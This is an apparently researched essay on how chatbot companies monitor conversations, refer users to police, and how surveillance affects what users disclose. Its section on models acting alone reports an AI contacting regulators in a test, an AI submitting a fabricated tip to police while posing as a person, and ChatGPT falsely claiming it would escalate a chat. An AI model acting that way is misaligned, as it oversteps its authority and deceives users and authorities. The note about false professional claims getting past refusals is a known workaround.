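The companies that run ChatGPT and Claude can read what users type, close their accounts and, in rare cases, call the police, whereas nobody checks the conversations of someone who runs a model at home. When deciding whether to report a user, both companies have had to guess what a stranger would do next. In 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who went on to kill eight people, and in 2026 Anthropic reported a man who said he had been joking.

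### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI looks for violence using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of known illegal images. If human reviewers find a serious enough breach, OpenAI closes the account and any others the user holds, and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.

When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates in more depth, using structured criteria and, in difficult cases, advice from mental health and behavioural experts. It notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. A reviewer can check the grounds for a ban by reading what the user wrote, but a referral to the police requires the reviewer to predict from the same text what the user will do.

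The people who review users' messages may not have time to do it well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to search. One woman who did the work felt she "read people's diaries for a living".

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat automatically, without a reviewer, when a user seemed to be fixating on violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). This will presumably happen to crime novelists more often than to most people. Users whose chats keep ending this way may temporarily lose access to their accounts.

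### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's staff disagreed about how to handle the account of the teenager who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, some employees thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged the company to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because, as O'Leary later wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

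On 10 February 2026 the same person killed two family members at home and then five students and an educator at a school in Tumbler Ridge, before dying by suicide. Al Jazeera's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026) reported that the attacker had consulted ChatGPT about mass murder for months.

A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company found a second account that its systems had missed. The ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT, and even a successful ban would not have warned the people in danger.

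Under the revised criteria O'Leary described, OpenAI can judge a risk to be imminent even if the user never mentions a target, a means and a time. She wrote on 26 February that work with outside experts on these criteria had begun "several months ago", so it probably started before the attack. The account may already have been closed for some time by then, and O'Leary does not mention any review of users OpenAI had banned under the old criteria.

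Canadian politicians summoned OpenAI's leaders, and the government threatened to regulate chatbots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. In September the government of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for failing to prevent the attack. Victims' families also sued.

Whether a report would have saved anyone is uncertain. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew the attacker well. One more warning might have changed nothing, or evidence of an interest in mass murder might have led officers to treat the attacker differently. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor quoted by the radio station 620 CKRM, wanted governments to consider a reporting rule, but she did not want people to see the decision as "something so easy that was overlooked".

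Hindsight does make it look easier, because everyone now knows which flagged account belonged to a killer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users wrote similar things that month and hurt no one.

### Two people Anthropic reported

On a Friday in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by 4 September. An Anthropic spokesperson described the company's safeguards process as "working as intended". The Standard obtained the police report and published the story in September, and Brinsa summarises it in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

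Anthropic had reason to take the messages seriously. Days later, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. The gap of nearly four days may mean that nobody read the messages over the weekend, or that staff read them and did not think the danger was immediate.

The second case began early on Saturday 26 September, when a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she wrote that she had got a new gun. *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026) describes what followed, drawing on the arrest report. Anthropic's monitoring picked up the statements, human reviewers read them because they were so severe, and the reviewers alerted the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said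 she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary".

That remark matters because people don't usually expect anyone else to read their diary. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) says the user was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could see her chats. The Florida law she allegedly broke covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. If a court decides that a message to a chatbot qualifies, it may be because the company monitors the conversation. Writing the same words in a paper notebook would probably not have been a crime.

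Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the woman's conversation with Claude as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August.

In the San Francisco case, Anthropic was assessing a threat against its own chief executive. Any employer would report that, but a user might wonder whether the company would also report a threat against a stranger. The Florida case suggests it would, at least for a threat against a sheriff's office.

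Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. OpenAI's stated test is narrower because the danger has to be imminent. But Anthropic's clause is a legal permission, and the company's reviewers may well apply a stricter test in practice. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. He does not argue that the company should have stayed silent in either case.

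In *AI Accomplices?* (November 2026), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for this kind of information. According to Brinsa, they examined what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about how they handle violent content. A study of public statements can show what a company hasn't explained, but not how its reviewers behave in practice.

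### Why most flagged users are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones, because so few people are dangerous. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. The classifier catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

It flags 990 dangerous users and 99,999 harmless ones. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is

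*p* × *c* / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) = 990 / (990 + 99,999) ≈ 1%

- *p* is the share of all users who are dangerous, here 1 in 100,000.
- *c* is the share of dangerous users the classifier catches, here 99%.
- *f* is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, here 0.1%.

The classifier would have to flag only about one in 100,000 harmless users, instead of one in 1,000, for half the flagged users to be dangerous. A sensible company would therefore not call the police based on a classifier alone.

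Human review can greatly improve the odds that a flagged user is dangerous. If reviewers correctly dismiss 99% of the harmless users and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the dangerous ones, those odds rise 90-fold. A second, deeper investigation that does equally well would raise them another 90-fold.

| Stage | Dangerous users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
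| After the classifier | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| After the first review | 891 | 1,000 | 47% |
| After the investigation | 802 | 10 | 99% |

Almost everyone the company now reports to the police is dangerous, but it has failed to report 198 other dangerous people. In 188 of those cases, the software flagged the person and staff decided against a referral, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

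The table is also too optimistic. It is accurate only if each stage adds new evidence, but a second reviewer mostly reads the same words as the first. If ten people make the same remark about a sheriff's office and one of them means it, rereading the remark won't reveal which one. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably distinguish hypothetical talk from talk that leads to harm, and gave the example of a writer working out a murder plot. Human reviewers have some of the same difficulty.

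At ten minutes each, a first review of about 101,000 flagged users would take nearly 17,000 hours, a year's work for about nine full-time reviewers. The workload would be larger for ChatGPT, which has many times more users than this example. Harmless people who keep using it can also be flagged again the next month.

### Counting referrals, bans and appeals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, Constantin reported. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users a year earlier, which would make that roughly one referral for every 3.5 million users. The referral count doesn't show how many cases led to an arrest or how many ended with police questioning someone who had been joking. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027.

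Companies report child sexual abuse far more often. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, so these reports are not referrals in the sense used here.

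They do help show what a legal duty to report violent threats might involve. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 15,079 reports of child abuse for the same six months, about 84% of which came from matching uploads against known images. Software can recognise a copy of an abuse image, and the image is illegal whatever the user intended. Violent threats can't be matched to known copies in this way, and their meaning depends on the person making them.

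Anthropic's page doesn't include the number of violence referrals, but it does show that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Software must have made most of those decisions, since reviewing each account for five minutes would have taken people about 950,000 hours. Many of the bans probably had nothing to do with dangerous requests. The total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or the rules on which countries may use Claude, and one spammer can open hundreds of accounts.

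Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. Users therefore appealed about 3.5% of bans and won about 10.6% of their appeals. (These shares are approximate, because some appeals may concern bans from before January.)

Neither figure measures the rate of wrongful bans. The people who didn't appeal include spammers with other accounts to use and honest users who didn't know they could appeal or expected a form letter. Those who did appeal are probably more likely to be innocent than the average banned user, though guilty users lose little by trying. The success rate also depends on who reviews the appeal. If the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake, a wrongful ban is counted as correct.

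If every reversal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts, or 0.37% of the total. If the other bans were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow this range by asking independent reviewers to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

### Whether companies report too little or too much

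The families and officials who want more reports can point out that users have already lost most of their privacy by the time a company decides whether to report them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, software had scanned the messages, employees had read them, and the company had judged them serious enough for a ban. Not telling the police protected very little of the attacker's privacy and left the people in danger without a warning. A ban alone might even make matters worse, because a dangerous person would learn that someone has noticed them and might move to a model that nobody monitors.

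They also object to leaving the decision to a company. CIPPIC notes that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for a national threshold above which companies would have to report people who plot violence.

American prosecutors also want more reports. On 3 December 2026, 21 of them signed letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, accusing many AI platforms of failing to act on "clear red flags". Sisak (2026) reports in *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* that they want humans to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to police or mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI says it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but it wrote that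 rule itself and can change it.

The prosecutors' letters cite three cases, including the suicide of a 14-year-old. These cases show that chatbots can be involved in terrible events, but not how often a report would have prevented one. Mother Jones (2026) notes that only a few attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge have occurred. Calling the police when the user is the one in danger raises different problems from calling them about a threat to others.

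A health ethics researcher writing in The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, compares chatbots with therapists because people confide in them in much the same way. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. But the researcher also argues that OpenAI had made "a clinical-style risk assessment it was never equipped to make". An OpenAI reviewer has only a transcript, while a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask what they meant and can offer treatment.

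This lack of context is the basis of Diab's case against a legal duty to report. In *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake*, the version of his essay that appeared in Unpublished, he argues that companies under such a duty would report anything ambiguous to be safe, and that the police, already short of time, would have to sort out the real threats. He also expects users who fear a police report to stop confiding in chatbots.

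A mistaken report can also seriously harm a harmless person. Armed officers may come to the door, and truthfully saying "I was joking" may not help, because a guilty person would say the same thing. Users can't tell in advance which remarks are risky, because the companies haven't published their thresholds in any detail.

Civil liberties groups worry that a duty could lead to surveillance. *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, warns that Canada's proposals could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance. Jenin Younes, an American civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far", though she took the danger of mass violence seriously. Her objection applies more strongly to small services that don't yet screen chats than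 to OpenAI and Anthropic, which already do.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* describes a proposal for mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing risk and independent enforcement. The proposal's supporters caution against putting reporting first because it raises privacy and constitutional problems.

Both complaints can be true, since a company may fail to report a killer and report someone who was only joking in the same year. Changing the threshold for reporting will reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better evidence about each user could reduce both, but getting it would require more monitoring or having officers question people in person. Police are better placed than a chatbot company to find out whether someone owns a gun, which is a good reason to report some cases that remain doubtful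 after review.

Companies will probably report more people even without a new law. OpenAI faces lawsuits from a government and from bereaved families over a report it didn't make, while someone the police visit unnecessarily is unlikely to win a comparable lawsuit.

### When a model contacts the authorities itself

In each of these cases, employees decided what to do. But many users first heard about AI reporting people in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and described a test in which the model had acted on its own. Researchers had given it evidence of serious wrongdoing at a fictional company, tools such as email, and instructions to act boldly. In some runs, the model tried to alert regulators or the press.

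Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described this behaviour on X, and many readers took it for a feature that would inform on customers. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called it a betrayal of trust. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour appeared only in tests with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. The critics were wrong to think Anthropic had built such a feature, but they had reason to worry about future use, since businesses now routinely give models access to email and the web.

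A model with such access contacted the police in July 2026, though not about a user. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted a made-up tip on a page that collected information on unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it presented itself as someone who might know about the case. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

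This was an accident in testing and is not evidence that Claude spies on anyone. It does show why a company reviews reports before sending them, since a person at Anthropic who read the tip first would presumably have stopped it.

Models can also mislead users about whether anyone is reading their conversations. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions for almost a month. When Brooks asked it to report its own behaviour to OpenAI, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag, but it had no such ability. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that OpenAI's safety tools, which work separately from the chatbot, repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

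### Courts, police and buyers

Outsiders can still obtain a conversation that was never flagged, because the company has stored it. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations or files, 620 requests for other data, such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. These are legal demands, which OpenAI must assess and may have to obey. In the following three months, OpenAI made more referrals of its own than the number of content requests it had received in those six months, although one request can cover several accounts.

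The largest dispute over stored chats arose from a copyright lawsuit, not from safety monitoring. The New York Times was suing OpenAI and wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to read its articles. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

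OpenAI objected to the order as an invasion of its users' privacy, though it also had an obvious interest in limiting the evidence against it. Its duty to preserve new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. While the duty to preserve new chats was in force, users who suspected that OpenAI was keeping deleted chats were right, though it was doing so because the court required it.

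Stored conversations are also worth money. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that a bidder has offered $10 million for the app, its user accounts and the chats. The offer reportedly depends on a court order that would allow the chats to be transferred without users being asked again. Disney is bidding separately for some of the technology, and the company says that deal excludes user data.

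This account is one blogger's reading of court filings, and it describes a bid, not a completed sale. If it is accurate, another company may come to own what people confided to an AI companion under the original company's privacy policy. Those people may include teenagers whom Character.AI barred from open-ended chats in November 2025.

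## Whether being monitored makes users less open

Diab warns of a chilling effect, in which users who fear being reported to the police stop confiding in chatbots. The closest thing to a large test of this began in June 2013, when newspapers started publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. PRISM had been running for years, so the change that month was in public awareness of it.

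### Searches and reading after Snowden

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Others were embarrassing, and the rest were among Google's most popular searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get someone into trouble. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance that June, searches that might bring trouble with the government fell by about 10%. Searches that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and mainly outside the United States.

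When an earlier version of the study came out, Tucker wrote that there were many possible reasons to expect no effect on searches, in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. According to two tweets linking to a report on the paper, Americans were giving up "forbidden words" altogether. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called that a wild exaggeration of a small but definite change.

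Google supplied only relative figures, scaled from 0 to 100, so a term's score could fall because people searched more for other things. Some users may also have switched to a more private search engine, but not many, since DuckDuckGo's traffic was still only 0.4% of Google's at the end of 2013.

Jonathon Penney (2016) had better data, because Wikipedia publishes raw counts of page views. Penney totaled the monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English-language articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The monthly average fell 19%, from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

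A simple average can't tell a sudden drop from a slow decline that was already under way. Penney therefore fitted a model that estimates the two separately:

*Y*ₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁ · *t* + *β*₂ · *D*ₜ + *β*₃ · *P*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

- *Y*ₜ is the total number of views in month *t*.
- *β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ the monthly trend before the disclosures.
- *D*ₜ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so *β*₂ is the sudden change.
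- *P*ₜ counts the months since the disclosures, so *β*₃ is the change in the trend.
- *ε*ₜ is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

Penney first estimated *β*₂ as a loss of 995,085 views a month, about a third of the total for May 2013. The estimate of *β*₃ was not statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that readers came back.

Everyone heard the news at about the same time, so Penney had no true control group. Part of the drop may also have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, and views in May were above the earlier average. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. Their average answer was 2.62, below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

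It is uncertain how long such effects last. Penney cites a study by Sören Preibusch that used data from the search engine Bing and the privacy browser Tor. It found that people changed their behaviour immediately but that the change "faded quickly". Both findings could be right if people soon tired of privacy tools but kept avoiding a few subjects.

### An experiment with news about surveillance

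In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues solved the problem of the missing control group by randomizing when people read about surveillance. Their 827 participants were representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, with a 70% chance each time that both would mention the collection of personal data. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the surveillance version described women deleting period-tracking apps in case their data was used against them.

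After reading, participants said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also search for information about it and, for some subjects, answer a personal question, or say that they weren't comfortable doing so.

| Behaviour | Same person, after an article about surveillance | People who saw more such articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an opinion | Comfort 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale | No clear difference |
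| Searching for information | Odds of being comfortable 13% lower | Somewhat less comfortable |
| Giving personal information | Odds of being comfortable 23% lower | No clear difference |

These effects are small. If 90% of people would normally answer a personal question, a 23% cut in the odds would lower that to about 87%. The estimated effect on sharing opinions varied a good deal between people, from a fall of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17. The researchers suggest that reactance might explain why a few people became more comfortable.

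Participants felt only slightly more closely watched after reading a surveillance article (an average of 3.77 out of 5) than after an ordinary one (3.69). Their comfort with sharing opinions fell by more than that. Perhaps they were reacting more to the particular harm in the story, such as a state using an app's data to enforce an abortion ban, than to a general feeling of being watched. If so, a news story about a chatbot user's arrest could discourage openness more than a privacy policy that describes the same monitoring.

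The comparison between people is weak evidence that the effects don't build up. Because the study assigned articles at random, nearly everyone read about 13 surveillance articles, so there were no heavily and lightly exposed groups to compare. The study may also understate how much people hold back in ordinary life. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back less in the study than at home because they trusted the university running it.

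*The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) reviews the earlier research and likewise reports that effect sizes "tend to be small". In an experiment summarised by Festic and colleagues, Stoycheff (2023) exposed 540 Americans to signs of either surveillance or content moderation on a website. Both provoked negative feelings, but only surveillance made people hold back. If chatbots are similar, monitoring makes users say less, while refusals, like content moderation, mostly annoy them.

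### When someone might read the chat

Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had people talk about their health and feelings with a virtual interviewer. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who thought no human was watching reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

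Users are probably open with chatbots partly because of the same belief that no person is reading. On ChatGPT or Claude, this is true of most messages, since reviewers see only a small part of the traffic, but a user can't know whether it is true of a particular message.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether people open up to a chatbot that promises to forget. Its 127 American participants each had two short conversations with the chatbot, a day apart, one about hobbies and the other about loneliness and lost relationships. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who wouldn't remember anything, and to the rest as a companion that would get to know them.

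The promise to forget made participants more comfortable when loneliness came up in the first conversation. They rated their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. Participants who had talked about hobbies the day before were about equally comfortable discussing loneliness with either chatbot. Participants didn't rate themselves as significantly more honest with the stranger, but honesty ratings averaged about 6.5 out of 7 with both chatbots, which left little room for an increase. They wrote an average of 84 words to the stranger and 71 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance.

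This experiment tested a chatbot's memory, which is different from monitoring because a chatbot can forget a conversation that its maker keeps. Cox and colleagues logged every message for technical purposes, including those that participants thought the chatbot would forget, but didn't read them. The stranger also promised not to judge, so its small advantage may have had little to do with forgetting.

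People do censor themselves when the likely reader is someone they know. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared a paid AI account with family, friends, colleagues or strangers, and interviewed 36 such users. People sharing an account could usually open each other's chats. Some interviewees wrote more politely or decided against typing a question. One wanted a fortune reading based on a birth date but hesitated to reveal anything so personal. Others deleted chats afterwards, used temporary ones or opened a free account for private questions.

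They had good reason to be careful. After a quarrel, one man asked the chatbot to agree that his girlfriend was in the wrong, and she read the chat and challenged him about it. A company reviewer is much less likely to find a user's chat, and the user will probably never meet the reviewer. So the study is good evidence that chatbot users can censor themselves, but weak evidence that company monitoring makes them do it.

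### Why worried users keep talking

Many chatbot users say they are worried about privacy but discuss private matters anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. As a group, they considered these conversations more sensitive than email but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. On a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong agreement, they gave an average of 40 to the statement that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and about 27% their mental health.

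These figures conflict less than they seem to. Someone can regard their medical history as sensitive and still tell a doctor about it. The survey also recorded which topics people discussed, not what they said, so a question about vitamins could count as a health conversation. A respondent who asked about depression but left out a suicide attempt would have looked like someone who wasn't holding back.

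Ignorance may explain part of the gap. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 American users and found that they seldom read privacy policies. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) observed ten computing students using a copy of ChatGPT for tasks that involved personal details, such as drafting emails and summarising documents. The students mostly concentrated on the task and gave privacy little thought. In a later session, an on-screen panel pointed out names, addresses and similar details before each message was sent, and the students protected more of them.

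Those students presumably already knew that an online service receives what they type, so the panel may have worked by reminding them. The details also belonged to fictional people. Ignorance can't explain the answers Tran and colleagues collected either, since their respondents already doubted that their chats would stay private. Ignorance better explains mistakes about specifics, such as how long a company keeps a flagged chat or whether an employee might read it.

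People may also keep disclosing out of resignation, because they think companies will get their data whatever they do, but respondents in the ChatGPT survey had not given up on privacy. They were mildly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history in return for more personalized answers (63 out of 100), but not their email (17). Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 25. The Korean account sharers also took precautions when a simple one was available. Resignation may still be common about conversations a company has already stored, which users have much less control over.

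The best-fitting explanation is that people disclose what they need to in order to get help. Gumusel and colleagues found that users were reluctant to share credit card and social security numbers, which a chatbot rarely needs. But a chatbot can't offer much advice about a rash or a failing marriage unless the user describes it.

For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had found a chatbot empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when it seemed to understand them, and some had told it about grief or trauma. Most did nothing to protect their privacy. They generally didn't think the chatbot cared about them as a person would, and one found it easier to confide in a computer program for that reason, much like the participants in the 2014 experiment.

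The interviews also suggest that a chatbot's benefits and users' ignorance of how their data is handled can together make people more open. A few participants assumed that a company offering an empathetic chatbot would take better care of their data, although a sympathetic tone is no evidence of that. Sympathy could also make people less open if it replaced an answer. One participant felt manipulated when a chatbot ignored an error or a refusal and responded only to the irritation it caused.

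In a survey of 898 Swiss internet users by Daoust-Braun and colleagues, people who noticed more surveillance and expected worse consequences held back more, and a stronger need to communicate online did not weaken this link. This seems to count against the benefits explanation, but a strong need could increase disclosure by the same amount however much surveillance people notice, which would leave the link unchanged. For example, a person with an alarming symptom may leave out embarrassing details because of monitoring and still tell the chatbot far more than a healthy person would.

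### False statements of purpose

Users can also respond to safety features by lying about why they are asking. Zheng and colleagues found that models adapted their replies to the motive a user supplied, so someone who isn't a nurse may get a better answer about lethal doses by claiming to be one.

None of these surveys and experiments measured how often users do this. A new detail after a refusal would not prove that the user was lying, since a real nurse might see no reason to mention her job until she is refused.

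If false claims became common, they would make honest ones less useful. Suppose 1,000 people ask about lethal doses, and 20 of them intend to harm themselves or someone else. Another 200 are health workers who say so. If nobody lies, a model can safely give all 200 a full answer. Now suppose word spreads that the claim works, and half of everyone else starts making it. The model then sees 600 supposed health workers, of whom 10 are dangerous. That is 1.7%, hardly better than the 2% among everyone who asked. (The numbers are invented.)

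In this example, 390 of the 400 liars mean no harm and only want an answer. Their lies make it harder for a model to help real nurses. A provider that notices the lies may start refusing nurses too, which would give users more reason to lie. Lies can also hide someone a safety feature is meant to protect. A suicidal person who claims to be a nurse may receive a table of doses instead of a crisis line.

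Leaving out details can do some of the same damage. A nurse who worries that a classifier will flag the word "overdose" might not mention that a patient has just taken one, although that detail could have led the model to answer. Even sensible privacy habits can mislead a safety system. The panel that Nezhad and colleagues tested had an option to replace real details with false ones. A false name is harmless in a draft email, but an adult who gives a false date of birth for privacy might end up under ChatGPT's teenage limits.

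A provider could estimate how often refusals lead users to lie by using Kireyev's method, which compares nearly identical prompts where the same model answered one and refused the other. If users mention a profession more often after the refusals, some are lying or some had not mentioned their job before. Finding accounts whose users claim to be a nurse one day and a police officer the next would help to separate the two, but the provider would have to examine people's chats even more closely.

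### Disclosure after a police referral

None of these studies compared what people told a chatbot before and after news of a police referral. Tran and colleagues published their survey in 2025, and Cao and colleagues held their interviews that summer, a year before Anthropic's reports to the police in San Francisco and Florida made the news. Users' attitudes may have changed since.

In the older survey, Tran and colleagues had each respondent judge 30 short scenarios in which someone else received the respondent's chats. Neither the recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) nor the purpose (advertising or fighting terrorism) made a detectable difference to how acceptable people found this. Getting their consent and removing identifying information each raised acceptance, but only by a few points on a 100-point scale. A police referral can't meet either condition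 very well, because it is useful only if it identifies the user, and asking permission first would warn a dangerous person.

Anthropic and OpenAI could measure the effect of such news by applying Penney's method to their own records. They would count conversations each week before and after the Florida arrest, using subjects such as cooking for comparison. To detect a chilling effect, they would need to count lawful conversations on subjects related to threats, such as anger at an employer, buying a gun or the plot of a crime novel, because a fall in threats themselves might mean only that the arrest had deterred people from making them.

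Even that count could mislead, because news of an arrest also makes people curious. Some would ask Claude about the case, and a few would type a mock threat to see what happened. The total could rise even as frightened users avoided these subjects. Tracking people who had discussed them before the arrest would give a clearer answer. Based on the evidence from 2013 and the Swiss experiment, I would expect a small average drop, mostly in subjects close to the reported case.

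## Safety responses to people in distress

A small average drop in openness could still be dangerous if it happens among people who are thinking about suicide. When users mention such thoughts, a chatbot might get them to a person who can help. But users who dread the chatbot's response may stop mentioning these thoughts. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people a week.

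Some people who confide in chatbots also wrongly believe that the law protects what they type as it protects what a patient tells a therapist. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found this belief when they interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health.

Chatbots usually respond to users in distress by giving the number of a crisis line or urging them to see a professional, which is milder than a police referral. Researchers call these responses escalation, a term that also covers connecting the user directly to a human.

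### Why people tell a chatbot first

Varadarajan and colleagues began with 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, written between January 2023 and January 2026. Software picked out 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress, and the researchers read 230 of those closely to develop 27 categories of experience. Posters differed on whether they wanted more or less escalation. One asked whether setting off every safety protocol would bring a human into the conversation, while another said a crisis message wouldn't help because they already knew the information.

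Annotators often disagreed about which category a passage belonged to, so the Reddit analysis is more useful as a source of survey questions than for counting how often each category appeared. The researchers then surveyed 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recently experienced mental health problems. About half (51.5%) had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most had access to care, since 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

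| Reason for turning to AI | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62% |
| Feared judgement or misunderstanding | 53% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40% |
| Could not afford professional help | 31% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29% |
| Thought the problem was not serious enough for a professional | 28% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21% |

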